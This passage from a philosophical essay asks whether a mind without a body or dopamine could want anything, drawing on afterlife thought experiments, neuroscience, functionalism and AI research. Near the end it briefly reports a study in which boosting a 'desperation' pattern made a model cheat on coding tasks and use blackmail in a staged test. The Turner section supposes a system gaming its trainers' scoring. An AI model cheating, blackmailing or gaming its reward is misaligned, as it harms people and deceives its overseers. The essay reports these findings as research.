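It is also unclear what would renew the baker's wishes. When he was alive, he got hungry every few hours because his body used up what he ate, but nothing gets used up in the world of images. If a loaf appears whenever he wishes for one, he has no reason to light the oven. *Disembodied Existence in an Objective World* (Yates, 1987) mentions in a note the theologian John Hick's related worry that people would make less moral progress in a world that changed to suit them and contained no hazards. The philosopher Bruce Reichenbach replied that other minds would have fixed desires about our thinking and would communicate them by telepathy. If the baker's dead brother insisted that he stop brooding over an old quarrel, the baker could not wish the demand away.

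The baker might also have conflicting wishes, such as wanting his brother to forgive him and wanting to prove his brother wrong. An image cannot satisfy every wish. If he wants his living daughter to recover from an illness, an image of her in good health will not be enough once he realises it is only an image. He could worry about her for years, even without a body to make him hungry or tired.

Price later argued, in his 1967 lecture *The Problem of Life After Death*, that a person who survived death would need more than memories. He recalled the saying that the Bourbons, the French royal family, had learned nothing and forgotten nothing in exile. If that had fully described their mental lives, he said, they would have stopped being persons until they returned to France. He thought that living as a person requires new experiences, and that evidence of personal survival must include signs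 of continuing purpose.

One of Price's examples was James Chaffin, a farmer in North Carolina who died in 1921, leaving everything to one of his four sons. About four years later, another son had vivid dreams in which his father told him to look in an old overcoat. A note in its lining led the family to a later will, which divided the property equally. Price took this as apparent evidence that the farmer still had a purpose after his death. The son may instead have half remembered something he had heard or seen. Even if we accept Price's interpretation, the farmer formed the purpose while alive, since he dated the second will 1919.

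Dreams are also an imperfect model for a mind with no biology. A dream tiger can frighten someone, but the dreamer still has a brain that releases dopamine and a heart that can race. Few of the patients with auto-activation deficit reported any dreams, so the dreams Price used as his model may depend on the brain systems that produce motivation.

### Doing dopamine's work with numbers

Neither Aquinas nor Price explains what would perform dopamine's function in a mind without a brain. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think many things could. On their view, a motive is anything that ranks outcomes and steers behaviour towards the higher-ranked ones, whatever it is made of. Chalmers appeals to this idea when he argues that his Vulcans have desires because their goals fit "the standard functional profile of desires".

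We can test the idea on one of dopamine's functions, making an animal willing to work for what it prefers. Salamone's rats could climb a barrier to get four pellets or get two without climbing. Suppose a program scores each option by multiplying the number of pellets by a number g and subtracting 1 if there is a barrier, then picks the option with the higher score.

| | Four pellets | Two pellets | Choice |
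|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, with barrier | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 | Four |
| g = 0.4, with barrier | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 | 0.8 | Two |
| g = 0.4, no barrier | 1.6 | 0.8 | Four |
| g = 0.4, with barrier, other arm empty | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 | 0 | Four |

The program makes the choices that Salamone's rats tended to make, with g in place of dopamine. When g is low, it still ranks four pellets above two but will do less work to get them. This shows that setting how much effort a reward is worth does not require a chemical. It does not show that the program works as a rat's brain does, or that it wants pellets.

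The body may also do a job that is harder to replace, which is to get the whole brain's attention. The computer scientist Colin Johnson, in *Does a Functioning Mind Need a Functioning Body?* (2005), observes that a brain does many things at once, which is a disadvantage when there is danger and everything needs to stop and attend to it. On this view, Damasio's somatic markers, such as a sudden wave of nausea or a pounding heart, could solve this problem because many parts of the brain detect them at the same time.

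Johnson then asks why such a marker has to be inside the body. An anxious man might scribble on a notepad without thinking, see the scribbles and realise that he is anxious. Johnson suggests that markers outside the body might be too slow, or might not reach enough of the brain at once. A computer could avoid both practical problems by storing an alarm signal where every process checks it. A mind with no biology would then need some signal that worked like a racing heart.

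The functionalist account is not enough to defend disembodied *conscious* minds. Chalmers notes that, on a standard version of it, even a philosophical zombie, which behaves much as a person does but has no experiences, could have unfelt desires. The account therefore explains what would make a mind without biology pursue things, but leaves open whether the mind would be aware of pursuing them.

### Having something to lose

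In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Damasio (2019) point out that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose giving robots a goal of their own, which is to stay within the limits they need to keep working. They would make the robots from soft materials full of sensors instead of armouring them, so that a robot could detect a tear or a dangerous temperature in its own skin. They suggest that such a robot might have an equivalent of feelings, which would motivate it and let it evaluate its behaviour.

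This proposal would give a machine a body, so it agrees with premise 3 more than it contradicts it, provided that "body" can include something artificial whose condition can go well or badly.

Damasio still connects consciousness with the body's needs. In a September interview, Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he says that it arises from homeostatic feelings, which inform an organism about the state of its own life. His main evidence is that damage to the brainstem, where the body's signals arrive, can abolish consciousness, while even large injuries to the cortex only impair it. But if the brainstem keeps the rest of the brain active, destroying it would end consciousness even if bodily signals were no part of consciousness.

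Damasio says in the interview that AI devices "are not living". They don't get hungry or thirsty, and a computer with a supply of electricity is not at risk of dying. Asked whether a vulnerable robot could become conscious, he says that it could, but that its consciousness would be different from ours. He stresses that its vulnerability would be different too, because although someone can unplug a robot or take an axe to it, it does not grow up, age and die as an animal does.

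Ageing seems unlikely to make the difference, because a person who stopped ageing at thirty would still have hunger, pain and a great deal to lose. If what matters is the risk of irreversible damage, an engineer could build a robot whose memory decayed whenever its battery ran down. When the interviewer asked about programming a robot to decay, Damasio agreed that it might be possible.

Damasio says bacteria regulate themselves and stay alive, but he doesn't think they feel anything or are conscious. "They're just doing it," he says. He therefore accepts that something can behave in ways that serve its needs without having feelings, though he would not call this choosing. This means he cannot treat useful, self-preserving behaviour in a machine as evidence that it feels, or expect a machine to do nothing because it lacks feelings.

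In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive and not only on processing information. Like Barrett, he traces emotions and moods to the brain's predictions about the body. He also notes that living things continually rebuild their own materials. He argues that we can't neatly separate what a brain does from what it is, the way we can separate a program from the computer that runs it, so we can't assume that copying a brain's activity into silicon would copy the experience.

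Like others before him, Seth compares this to the weather. A computer can simulate a storm without anything getting wet. The comparison supports his argument only if feeling is like rain. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding only requires producing the right outputs from the inputs. If feeling is more like addition, a good enough simulation of a feeling would be a feeling. Seth does not claim to have ruled this out, and he thinks conscious machines would become more plausible as machines became more like living things.

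If Seth's argument succeeded, it would support premise 3 by showing that a mind that was not alive could not feel. It would leave open whether such a system could pursue anything, which we can examine by looking at existing systems.

### Machines that keep going

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that each system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put the figure for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To finish a programming task of that length, a system has to break it into steps, detect when a step fails and try something else, all without dopamine or a living body.

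This is good evidence that goal-directed behaviour does not require either, but it is not evidence that the system is conscious. A system that isn't conscious is not a disembodied mind in the sense that matters here. Suri would expect this result, since he thinks an action can suit a situation without a feeling of motivation. Someone who holds premise 2 can also accept it, by saying that the machine only behaves as if it favoured something.

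These systems also depend on others to get started. A language model produces nothing until it is given text to continue, so it is a little like the professor with auto-activation deficit. A simple program can keep the model working for hours by feeding its output back to it, but the task usually still comes from a person.

It is tempting to suppose that "reward" gives these systems something to want, since developers use rewards to train them. A small example shows why this does not follow. Suppose a program chooses between a polite reply and a rude one, and a single number θ (theta) sets the probability p of the polite one:

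p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At first θ is 0, so p is 50 percent. Each time the program chooses the polite reply, the trainer gives a reward R, and a standard rule raises θ by a × R × (1 − p), where a controls the speed of learning. If a is 1 and R is 2, the first polite reply raises θ by 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1, and p rises to about 73 percent. If the trainer then stops giving rewards, the program will still choose the polite reply about 73 percent of the time, though it contains nothing that represents the reward or aims at getting it.

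The size of the reward need not reflect anything the program experiences either. If the trainer had set R at 2,000 and a at 0.001, θ would have risen by the same amount. If R measured pleasure, two identical programs with identical behaviour would have differed a thousandfold in pleasure.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewards strengthen whatever processes in the system led to them, and that those processes may aim at something else or at nothing. In a roughly similar way, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people don't usually eat in order to have descendants. A system could still come to pursue its reward, for instance if it learned how its trainers scored it and acted to raise the score. We would have to study the system to find out, because calling something a "reward" does not show that the system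 pursues it.

### Patterns that stand for emotions

Some researchers have looked inside language models for something that works like emotion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak and colleagues (2025) studied how models infer a writer's emotions. They found that particular parts of the models represented emotions, and that altering representations of related features, such as whether an event was pleasant, changed the emotion the model inferred. But recognising that a writer is afraid is different from being afraid, and the study did not test whether these representations affected which actions the models took.

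In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in one of the company's models that corresponded to emotions such as joy, calm and desperation. The patterns were related to the model's stated preferences between pairs of activities, and artificially strengthening a pattern changed those preferences. Strengthening the desperation pattern also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to use blackmail in a staged test. The researchers say that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

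These patterns resemble Damasio's as-if body loop, because they influence choices as an emotion might, without a bodily reaction. But the model learned them from text by people who had bodies, so, like the baker's wishes, they may be left over from lives with real hunger, fear and pain. A mind with no biology and no human writing to learn from might have nothing like them.

The experiment also does not show whether the model needs these patterns to prefer anything, since strengthening a pattern can change a preference that would have existed without it. Researchers could test this by suppressing all the patterns at once. If the model still consistently chose some activities over others, its preferences would not depend on its representations of emotion. If it became indifferent, that would suggest that ranking outcomes requires something that works like affect, even in a machine, but we would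 still not know whether the machine had ever felt it.
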